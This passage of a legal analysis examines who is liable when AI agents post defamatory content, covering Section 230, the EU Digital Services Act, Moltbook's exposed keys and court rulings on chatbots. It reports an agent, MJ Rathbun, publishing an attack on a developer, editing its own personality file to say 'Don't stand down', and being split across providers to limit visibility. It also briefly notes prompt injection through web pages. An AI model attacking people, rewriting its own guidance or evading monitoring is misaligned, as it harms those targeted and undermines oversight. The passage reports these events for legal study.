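The deployer did come forward, but anonymously. They called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The OpenClaw agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. It used models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. When it reported comments from other people, the deployer usually told it to respond without asking first. The deployer said they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the deployer told it to "act more professional",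 but kept it running for six days after the attack.

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down." The deployer did not know when that line was added, because the agent could edit the file itself.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running, but the deployer could have sent it a message during those eight hours. The deployer could also have invented the whole account, including the personality file.

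Shambaugh's estimate seems reasonable, but a court would want more than an unsworn statement from an anonymous person who benefits from looking less responsible. A deployer who merely let the agent answer its critics may only have been careless.

In the United States, a victim who cannot identify the deployer can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order the platform to hand over the account's email address and connection records. Many courts first require some evidence that the claim is sound, to protect anonymous speakers. A New Jersey court set out an influential version of this test in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001). The victim may then need a second order to make an internet provider name its customer. These steps cost money before the main case begins, and they may still not identify a deployer who used a throwaway email address and disguised the connection. Under GitHub's terms, somebody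 was solely responsible for MJ Rathbun's account, but Shambaugh could not learn from the terms who that was.

### Moltbook's exposed keys

Even if a victim knows who registered an agent, that may not prove who posted. At the end of January 2026, researchers from Wiz within minutes found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what each visitor can do, but Moltbook had set no limits. Wiz could read 1.5 million agents' API keys and could have used them to post as any agent on the site.

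Wiz could also rewrite existing posts, and changed one as a test. Moltbook's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the API keys, but they could still rewrite posts for another 75 minutes. Moltbook closed the last gap on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the keys as effectively an agent's proof of identity. If an agent accused someone of theft in those first days, its owner could plausibly say that a stranger had used its key or altered the post.

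Wiz also found that Moltbook had no way to tell whether a post came from an AI or from a person with a script. The puzzle Moltbook added in February doesn't solve this, because a person can give it to a chatbot to solve. By June, Moltbook counted only 206,839 (about 7%) of its 2.9 million registered agents as human-verified, though many of the rest may never have posted.

### Tracing an agent to a person

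Operators could do more to link agents to their owners, and some proposed laws would require it. One way is to verify the owner's account, as Moltbook does by asking the owner to post a tweet. The tweet proves that whoever controlled that X account claimed the agent. It doesn't prove the person's name, because X allows pseudonyms and people can sell or lose control of their accounts. Checking an identity document would usually give a victim someone to sue, unless the document was stolen or borrowed.

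But the operator then has to keep sensitive records. Moltbook meant to keep agent owners' email addresses private, but Wiz found them in the same open database as the API keys. A leak of identity documents would be worse. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through one of its contractors. An operator could instead have a separate firm check the documents and pass on only a code, which the firm would match to a name if a court ordered it. The operator would then hold less sensitive data, but the firm would become an attractive target for hackers.

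Agents can also sign their messages. The agent's software holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each message. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the message came from the holder's software and that nobody has altered it. This is safer than Moltbook's API keys, which the site stored so that it could recognise them. With signatures, the site needs to store only public keys, which a thief can't use to post.

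Signatures have their own weaknesses. Someone who breaks into the owner's computer can steal the private key. A stranger can also plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and whatever the agent then posts will carry a valid signature. A signature identifies only a key, so somebody still has to record whose key it is. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, signs its requests to websites, so a shop can verify that the visitor is OpenAI's agent but cannot tell which customer sent it. If an agent used the same key everywhere, websites could combine their records and track its owner across them. Using a different key for each site would prevent this, but it would make it harder to trace an agent that causes trouble on several sites.

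Neither method can show whether a person told the agent to make the accusation. For that, a court would need a log of the instructions the agent received and the steps it took. The platform normally has only what the agent posts. A model provider has the instructions sent to its model, but MJ Rathbun's deployer split the work among several providers, and a deployer who runs a free model at home uses no provider. The fullest log is likely to be on the deployer's computer, where the deployer can edit or delete it.

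Software can make later edits to the log detectable. Each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, and the agent regularly sends the latest fingerprint to the platform. If the deployer later changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. A deployer can still leave something out when the log is first written, or delete the whole log. US courts can punish a party who destroys evidence after learning of a likely lawsuit, but this does little to deter a deployer the courts can't identify.

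Logs also threaten privacy the most, because they record whatever the agent handles. Wiz could read 4,060 private conversations between agents on Moltbook, and some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. A log complete enough to show that a deployer never ordered the accusation against the teacher might also contain much of the deployer's private correspondence.

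## Whether Section 230 protects a US platform from claims over agents' posts

If the schoolteacher in Case A can't find the deployer, or the deployer has no money, she will probably sue the platform. In the United States, the platform's main defence is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 after two New York courts had treated similar online services differently. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe to a library or bookshop. CompuServe had not reviewed the newsletter that allegedly defamed the plaintiffs, so it was liable only if it knew or should have known about the defamation. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state court treated Prodigy as a publisher, like a newspaper that prints readers' letters, because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive material. Online services could therefore reduce their legal risk by not moderating,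 and Congress wanted to remove this "perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content", as the Ninth Circuit recounted in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

### What the platform has to show

Section 230 protects a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" from claims that would treat it as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An interactive computer service is roughly any system that lets many users connect to a server, so Moltbook, X and ClawHub clearly qualify.

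Courts decide whether a claim treats the platform as a publisher by asking what the platform would have had to do to avoid liability. If it would have had to monitor other people's content, Section 230 bars the claim. Defamation is the clearest example, because the wrong is publishing the false statement.

Complaining to a platform usually doesn't remove its protection under Section 230. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person had posted fake advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to act, but a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. So Moltbook could read the teacher's letter, leave the post up and still have a defence. Even a judgment against the deployer might not get the post removed. In *Hassell v.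 Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court overturned an order requiring Yelp to remove reviews that a trial court had found defamatory.

Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking, among others, but none for ordinary defamation. Whether it protects the platform from the teacher's claim therefore depends almost entirely on who provided the post.

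### Who provides a post that no person wrote

An information content provider is any "person or entity" that is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Software is not a person and is probably not an entity. A platform that hosts outside agents therefore has to point to someone else who is at least partly responsible for the post. It doesn't need to know that person's name, because Section 230 also covers anonymous posts.

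The obvious candidate is the deployer, who chose the agent's goal, often wrote its personality file, and connected it to the platform. The definition includes people who are responsible "in part", so the deployer can qualify without having picked the words. The Ninth Circuit treated an agent as its user's tool in Amazon's case against Perplexity, though under a different statute. OpenAI made a similar argument about ChatGPT when the radio host Mark Walters sued it for defamation. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company pointed to terms of use that make users "responsible" for outputs and called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool".

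Section 230 may protect the platform even if the deployer never meant to publish anything about a teacher. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a handyman had emailed a website about museum security to say that a lawyer owned art looted by the Nazis, and he later said he never expected the editor to publish it. The Ninth Circuit held that the editor's protection depended on whether a reasonable person in the editor's position would have thought the email was meant for publication. The operator of an agent network can reasonably think that anything arriving through an owner's account is meant for publication.

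The model developer is more closely connected to the words of a post than the deployer is. A deployer who tells an agent to be friendly and talk about education has contributed nothing to an accusation of theft that the agent posts, whereas the developer built the model that wrote it. But a developer that only published the model for anyone to download had no contact with the agent or the post. Calling that developer responsible for every sentence the model produces would require a very broad reading of "responsible".

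It doesn't matter to the platform whether the provider is the deployer or the developer, as long as the platform is neither, but it could matter a lot to the teacher, because Section 230 protects users as well as services. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who reposted someone else's article. If a court held that the developer alone had provided the accusation, the deployer could claim to be a user who had only passed it on, and the teacher might lose against both the deployer and the platform. A court could avoid this by holding the deployer partly responsible, which seems right because the deployer started the agent and gave it an account.

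The teacher's best argument is that nobody else provided the post. No person wrote the accusation, chose it or foresaw it, so calling anyone responsible for creating it is odd. If the platform can't point to another provider, it doesn't meet the statute's conditions. Under copyright law, a work can already be treated as having no human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture that, according to the applicant, a machine had made on its own.

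This argument fits the text, but courts will probably reject it. "Responsible" is broader than "author", and people are often responsible for things they set in motion without planning the details. The argument would also put a platform that only hosted the post back in the position of CompuServe or Prodigy, where moderating might count against it. The argument would fail if the agent belonged to a company with legal personality. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Delaware officials had announced a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, and such a firm would plainly be an "entity".

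No court seems to have decided who counts as the provider of an autonomous agent's post under Section 230. The closest rulings concern AI-made content that people chose to post. For example, Judge John Mendez held that Section 230 conflicts with a California law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

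### When the platform helps to create the content

A platform that is partly responsible for creating or developing a post is itself an information content provider, and it loses Section 230 protection for that post.

The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people looking for shared housing and required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit held that a site helps develop content if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by requiring answers that allegedly led to housing discrimination. But it kept its protection for an open "Additional Comments" box because, as *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) explains, the site didn't tell users what to write there. The court also gave an example close to Case A. An editor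 who corrects spelling stays protected, but one who deletes "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork has helped make it libelous.

Roommates.com lost Section 230 protection but still won the case, because the same court held in 2012 that the housing laws don't apply to a person's choice of roommate.

In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a social network kept its Section 230 protection even though it had allegedly recommended drug-related groups to a user, Wesley Greer, and emailed him when someone replied to his post. Greer had used the site to look for heroin, and died after taking heroin that contained fentanyl. The court found that the recommendations and emails were "content-neutral tools" because they worked the same way whatever people were discussing.

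In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), by contrast, the defendant had changed the information. It sold background reports based on court records, and the plaintiffs alleged its summaries left out important facts, such as that a charge had been dropped. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, held that Section 230 does not protect a company whose own processing made the information inaccurate. Villanueva considers this the most useful comparison for an AI that answers questions about other people's posts. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a court more recently treated the data company LiveRamp as the content provider of the dossiers it sells about people.

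Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects personalised feeds. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated a platform's selection of posts as expression under the First Amendment. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that the Fourth Circuit and a New York appeals court have since continued to protect recommendation algorithms. Those two courts have the better argument, because every publisher expresses something by choosing what to print, and Congress passed Section 230 to protect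 services that make such choices.

The two cases that come closest to involving AI agents concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because Meta's software had allegedly optimised how the advertisements looked. In *Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, scammers had allegedly used Meta's generative AI to write and illustrate advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, Judge Richard Seeborg gave the example of a scammer who asks for an advertisement promising astronomical weekly returns, to which the AI adds lines of its own, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The scammers inspired such language, but Seeborg wrote that it "is still the creation of Meta".

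On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. The two rulings differed based on whether Meta's software had written any of the words. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies from someone else but not text it creates.

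The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway. Their argument that Meta had helped to make the false statements turned the case into one about securities fraud, and in June Seeborg dismissed it under a federal statute that blocks such suits when they are brought under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason.

### A model's own words

In *Bouck*, the AI was helping a customer write an advertisement. A chatbot that answers a question raises the problem more directly. No court seems to have held that Section 230 protects such an answer, and none had as of February, according to *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026).

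Baughman is not neutral, because she represents Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who is suing Google over false statements by its AI, including that he shot a man in the leg. But Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss the case, which suggests that a Section 230 defence is weak, although Google may still raise it later. Google argued instead that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people, or knowledge that the statements were false. The Delaware Superior Court rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Walters lost his case against OpenAI in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, also without a ruling on Section 230.

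Lawsuits over sexual images made by Grok may produce the first clear decision. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March, in a case that could test the limits of Section 230 (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

Some lawyers think the companies should win. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes Louis Shaheen's argument that the statute's wording protects chatbots because they are interactive computer services and their outputs come from what third parties supply. Users write the prompts, and other people wrote nearly all the text the model learned from. The statute also expressly covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes a chatbot summarising a news article. Reason also argues that excluding generative AI from Section 230 could harm innovation.

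Graham Ryan predicts the opposite in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, expecting courts to deny protection to AI systems that materially contribute to creating or developing content. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting. His remark, quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*, is not a ruling. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said it doesn't cover generative AI, but courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after passing a law.

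Ryan's side has the stronger argument when a model invents something. A company has a reasonable claim to protection if its chatbot correctly reports that a newspaper accused the teacher of theft, because the newspaper provided the accusation. But if the chatbot makes the accusation up, no third party provided it. The people whose writing trained the model did not write the accusation and are not responsible for it, and neither is a user who only asked whether the teacher is good at her job.

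Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that AI companies have emphasised the First Amendment rather than Section 230. It isn't settled whether a model's output counts as speech.

### Case A with an outside agent, Grok, or the platform's own model

If an outside agent accuses the teacher on Moltbook, and Moltbook only hosts the post, Section 230 will probably defeat her claim against Moltbook, because the deployer, or at least the developer, is another information content provider. Her best chance would be in the Third Circuit, if Moltbook's algorithm had recommended the post to people there. *Anderson* might not help her if readers had found the post by searching for her name, because the court suggested that TikTok might have been protected if the girl had found the video through a search.

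Moltbook can also supervise agents without losing this protection. It can delete some posts and leave others up, which Congress wanted to encourage, and it can use AI to do so. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that X did not lose its protection by moderating with generative AI. Rewriting posts is riskier. Moltbook would have created the libel itself, like the editor who deletes "not", if its AI shortened a post saying that the police had cleared the teacher of theft and left out that they had cleared her.

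If Grok invents an accusation and posts it on X, Section 230 will probably not protect X. X runs the @grok account and chose to let it reply in public, so X is at least partly responsible for the reply. X could argue that its sister company xAI provided the words, but that helps only if X had no part in creating them. X could also blame the user for asking a question that invites a false answer, such as "Why did this teacher steal the money?" But the statute allows more than one party to be responsible for the same content, so the user's share of responsibility doesn't remove X's. X has a much stronger defense if Grok only repeats an accusation from another account and makes clear where it came from.

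The hardest case falls between these two, where an outside agent makes the post but the platform supplies its instructions or its model. Moltbook's instruction file has agents check the feed regularly and perhaps comment or post. That is a general invitation to write something, like the "Additional Comments" box, and doesn't contribute to an accusation of theft. If the file instructed agents to expose wrongdoing by real people, Moltbook would be asking for the kind of statement that defames people, and *Roommates.com* would favour the teacher. A file that rewards agents for getting attention is harder to classify. It makes outrageous posts more likely, but it applies to every subject, so a court that followed *Dyroff* would probably call it neutral.

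An operator takes on more legal risk by supplying the model than by supplying general instructions. Suppose Meta let people run their Moltbook agents on its own Muse model, and Muse invented the theft. Under *Bouck*, the words would be Meta's creation even though the deployer had set up the agent. The teacher's case would be stronger than the one in *Bouck* because the scammers there wanted to deceive people, while this deployer did not, and the only false part of the post would have come from Meta's model. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's decision at an early stage of the case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

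### Claims about actions, promises and design

Section 230 covers claims that treat a defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and much of what agents do is not publishing. The shop in Case C complains that an agent entered its site and bought things, so the statute gives neither the customer nor the developer a defence. Platforms that handle transactions face the same limit. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's ban on processing bookings for unlicensed holiday rentals. The ban applied only to bookings, so the websites could obey it without checking or removing any listings.

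In Case B the harm comes from a file that someone else published, so Section 230 is more relevant. The Third Circuit held in *Green v. America Online* (2003) that "information" includes a malicious program that one user sends to another. A registry like ClawHub that merely stores a destructive add-on therefore has a good defence. It could lose that defence by helping to write the add-on. In 2025 another appeals court revived the US government's case against EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for vehicle software, because the company had allegedly worked with the makers of illegal emissions software.

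A platform can also become liable by breaking a promise to remove a post. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and she said that a Yahoo executive had promised to have them removed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim but not a claim based on the promise. If someone at Moltbook tells the teacher that the post will come down, and she relies on this, she may gain a claim if it stays up.

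Other plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men had died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Two of the families argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap had made the filter itself and could have made it safer without monitoring anyone's messages.

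Plaintiffs have since used this approach against whole social networks. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so the verdict is not final.

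A design claim would probably not help the teacher if an outside agent accused her. She could argue that Moltbook should have built a filter against false accusations, but a filter is a way of monitoring posts, and her injury comes entirely from what the post said. The owners in Case B may have a stronger design claim if Moltbook's instruction file told agents to install whatever other agents recommended. They could base it on that instruction, which Moltbook would have written and could change without monitoring posts.

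### Fighting a case before an appeal

A platform usually raises Section 230 in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before the parties exchange evidence. Platforms hoped to appeal immediately if the judge refused, but the Ninth Circuit ruled out the main way of doing so on 10 August 2026, in *California v. Meta*. Meta had tried to appeal after a federal judge allowed much of the litigation by state attorneys general, school districts and local governments to proceed. These cases were part of a group of about 2,400 lawsuits, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026).

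Federal courts normally hear appeals only after a final judgment. They make an exception for a few rights that a trial would destroy, such as the immunity that sometimes protects government officials from being sued. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 gives no such right because it is a defence to liability, which a court can still apply on appeal after a trial. Meta relied on the statute's words "No cause of action may be brought", but the judges read them to mean that Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. In 2016, the Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about early appeals.

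EFF, which supported Perplexity against Amazon, called the result absurd. It pointed out that the full Ninth Circuit said in *Roommates.com* that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". EFF fears that small services will remove lawful posts because they can't afford years of litigation, even if they would win. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, explains that the normal rule exists because companies could otherwise make cases longer and more expensive by appealing each decision separately.

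The panel's legal reasoning is stronger than EFF's, though EFF is right about the cost. *Roommates.com* was not about the timing of appeals, and when Congress wants to protect defendants from a trial, it usually says so clearly.

The cost to an agent platform's operator will depend on how unusual the case is. A judge can still dismiss a simple hosting case at the start, and the ruling doesn't affect a platform that wins at that stage. But courts are becoming more reluctant to dismiss cases in which a platform's AI allegedly contributed to the content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Blavin represented defendants in *California v. Meta*, but *Forrest* and *Bouck* support the observation. An operator that supplies the model or the instructions for outside agents may therefore have to hand over internal documents,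 pay experts and go through a trial before an appeals court decides whether Section 230 applied, so many would rather settle.

The remaining way to appeal early is for the trial judge to certify an uncertain legal question for immediate appeal, which the appeals court can then agree to hear. The question of who provides an autonomous agent's post would be a good candidate, because it is mostly about the meaning of the statute. But a judge can refuse to certify a question, and the judge in the social media litigation had already refused Meta's request to certify an earlier ruling on Section 230.

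## Whether the EU hosting exemption covers what agents post

In the European Union, the schoolteacher in Case A can strengthen her claim by complaining to the platform, because Moltbook might have to pay her if it then left the post up. In the United States, Moltbook could usually ignore her complaint and keep its defence.

The exemption is in Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the company is based. The exemption protects a service that stores "information provided by a recipient of the service" at the recipient's request. The host must either have no actual knowledge of the illegal content or remove it promptly after learning of it. The exemption doesn't apply if the recipient is acting under the host's authority or control. Nearly the same rule has existed since the e-Commerce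 Directive of 2000, so courts still rely on older cases.

A host that fails one of these conditions isn't automatically liable, because the teacher still has to prove a claim under national law. The exemption matters mainly for damages, since Article 6(4) lets courts order even a host that meets every condition to end an infringement, which may mean taking a post down. A Munich appeals court applied this in *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (OLG München, 2026), holding that a social network may have to stop hosting a fake profile after the person it imitates complains.

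### Whether the deployer provided the post

The DSA defines a recipient as a natural or legal person who uses an intermediary service. An agent is neither, so a platform has to argue that the deployer is the recipient. The teacher would reply that the deployer did not choose to accuse her and may never have heard of her.

The platform has the better argument. Article 6 requires the recipient to have provided the information, but not to have written or read it. Someone who uploads a film without watching it has still provided the film. By the same reasoning, a deployer who opens an account and connects software to it so that the software can post there has provided the posts.

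A German decision about a business's own chatbot supports this. The website chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, wrongly presented the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The comparison is limited because the case was about unfair competition and Aesthetify had chosen what its chatbot would talk about. But if an agent's statements can be its deployer's own conduct, the deployer has probably provided them too.

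The requirement that the host store the information at the recipient's request raises a similar problem, because no person asked Moltbook to store this particular post. A court would probably treat connecting the agent as a standing request, just as setting a phone to back up photos every night is a request to store them.

If courts rejected these arguments, platforms would be worse off than under Section 230. An American platform can point to anyone else who is responsible for the content, including the model's developer. Article 6 requires someone who uses the platform's service, and a developer that merely published a model for download doesn't use it. If the deployer were not the recipient, there would usually be no recipient, and Moltbook would lose the exemption for posts it had no part in, a result courts have good reason to avoid.

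### Active hosts and Moltbook's instructions

A host can also lose the exemption by taking an active role in what users post. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, distinguishes this from a neutral role. In *Google France* (2010), the Court held that charging for advertisements did not by itself make Google active, but that helping to write them would be relevant to whether it was. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a dispute over cosmetics sold on eBay without L'Oréal's permission, it held that eBay would lose the exemption for offers it had helped to promote or present more attractively.

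A broad reading of *L'Oréal* would leave few modern platforms with an exemption, since nearly all of them promote some posts over others. *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) ruled out that reading. The Court held that YouTube doesn't gain specific knowledge of illegal videos by indexing videos and recommending them based on what each user has watched. The DSA's preamble now contains the same rule. EU law therefore protects personalised feeds more than the American appeals court did when it ruled against TikTok in *Anderson*, and Moltbook can rank its agents' posts without much risk of losing the exemption.

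Moltbook's instruction file puts the exemption at greater risk, because Article 6(2) removes it when the recipient acts under the host's authority or control. The preamble gives the example of a marketplace that sets its traders' prices. Moltbook could reply that its file directs only the agents, and that the recipient is the deployer, who can disconnect an agent at any time. That reply is not enough, because the deployer acts on Moltbook only through an agent that Moltbook partly directs.

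A sensible court would ask whether the instructions affected the content that caused the harm. Under the preamble, a host plays an active role if that role gives it knowledge of, or control over, the information itself. Telling agents to check the feed and perhaps post something gives the host neither, though telling them to expose dishonest people would come much closer. If Meta also supplied the model that wrote the accusation, it would be doing far more than helping to write an advertisement and could hardly claim to be neutral.

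### Whether a moderation agent's knowledge counts

A host can lose the exemption if it knows about specific illegal content, but not just because it knows that some agents post lies. For damages claims, it can also lose the exemption if it is aware of facts from which a diligent business would have realised that the content was illegal, according to *L'Oréal*.

Under Article 7, Moltbook can have its own agent check every post for illegal content without losing the exemption for that reason alone, as long as it does so voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. In *YouTube and Cyando*, the Court had already held that searching automatically for copyright infringements did not make YouTube an active host.

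The agent's findings may still count against Moltbook. Under the DSA's preamble, hosts can gain knowledge through their own investigations, and Article 7 doesn't excuse a host that finds illegal content and leaves it up. No EU court seems to have decided whether a host knows about a warning that its software generated but no employee read. The warning should count as knowledge if it was clear and the software is reasonably reliable, because a diligent business would act on it. Otherwise an operator could avoid knowledge by keeping employees out of its moderation system. But a single warning from an unreliable tool proves little, and the add-on scanners compared in *After the Party* often gave conflicting results.

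This question matters more in Case B than in Case A. A scanner can often detect that an add-on deletes files, but an accusation that a teacher stole money reads the same whether it is true or false, so even an excellent moderation agent couldn't tell that it was defamatory.

The teacher will therefore have to send a notice. Article 16 requires hosts to provide a way to send one, and a notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal content if a diligent host could recognise from it that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A bare denial might not be enough, but a letter from her employer confirming that no money was missing probably would be. Moltbook couldn't avoid gaining this knowledge by having an agent handle complaints, because the test is what a diligent host could have learned from the notice.

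In a 2011 decision about a blog, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out a procedure for cases in which the host can't tell who is right. The host forwards the complaint to the author and deletes the post if the author doesn't answer in a reasonable time. If the author gives a substantial reply, the complainant has to respond with evidence. This helps the teacher if the deployer has abandoned the agent or has no idea where the accusation came from. But the agent might answer the host's email itself and invent convincing details.

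### Removing a post that agents keep rewriting

Once a host knows about illegal content, it has to remove it or block access "expeditiously", but the DSA sets no general deadline in hours. Removing one post may not help the teacher much if other agents have already repeated it in different words.

Article 8 bars EU countries from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, but courts can still order hosts to look for particular content. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove insults about her and posts with an equivalent meaning. The Court of Justice allowed such orders if the host can use automated search tools and doesn't have to assess differences in wording itself.

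An order of this kind would cover a post in which an agent replaced "stole" with "embezzled". It probably wouldn't cover a post saying that the school's cash box had been safer since the teacher left, because the host would have to work out what that implied. Language models can now make many of these judgments cheaply, so victims may ask courts to go further than the Court did in 2019.

### Posts by the platform's own agent

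If Grok accuses the teacher, X would have trouble meeting the first condition, because X runs the @grok account and a host can't be the recipient of its own service. Under the DSA's preamble, the exemption also doesn't cover information that comes from the host itself.

X could blame the user's question, but that argument is as weak here as it is under Section 230. X could also argue that its sister company xAI is the recipient because it is a separate legal person. This fits the definition better, but X would then have to show that xAI, a company in its own group running an official feature of its service, was not acting under X's authority or control.

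On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false claim through the @grok account on X (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok had posted that taxpayers fund Campact, a German campaign group that relies on private donations. The court reasoned that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it on that account. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German, for German users, and about a German association.

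The order was a preliminary injunction. heise online's *LG Hamburg* notes that xAI could challenge it and that only a judgment in the main proceedings could set a precedent. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a broader rule that makes operators liable for any false statement by a chatbot that the public can read. But that summary is AI-generated, and an order about one sentence by Grok is weak support for such a rule.

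A Munich court examined the hosting exemption more closely in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In January 2026, a search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began by confirming the suspicion of a scam. The summary said the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and linked it to unrelated companies. The publisher complained on 2 February, but a similar summary appeared on 10 February.

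On 28 May, LG München I (2026) held that the summaries were Google's own content. Google's software had organised the answer in its own words, and none of the linked pages contained the supposed connection between the companies. Google alone controlled the software and could have compared its summary with the sources. German courts protect ordinary search engines because people need them to use the internet. The judges accepted that need but found that people can manage without AI summaries. They also worried that a victim would otherwise have nobody to sue, because no other website had made the accusation.

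The court therefore refused Google the exemption in Article 6. It didn't decide whether a company has to check such a summary before receiving a complaint, since Google had received one and hadn't corrected the problem. The judges expected Google to compare the summary with its sources after a complaint even if the error wasn't obvious, which is more than German law requires of ordinary search engines. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this part of the decision may matter more for search engines than the finding that the summaries were Google's own.

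This injunction is also provisional. Foo reported on 12 June, in *Google to appeal German court ruling assigning liability for AI Overviews false claims*, that Google planned to appeal, and no appeal judgment seems to have followed. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for false summaries. But the court refused an injunction because the summary in that case, read as a whole, wasn't false.

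Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view in a trade-mark case. A perfume distributor objected to AI-generated search answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The Berlin judges thought an ordinary user would see these answers as a new format for search results. The search engine had not presented the answers as its own and did not determine their content.

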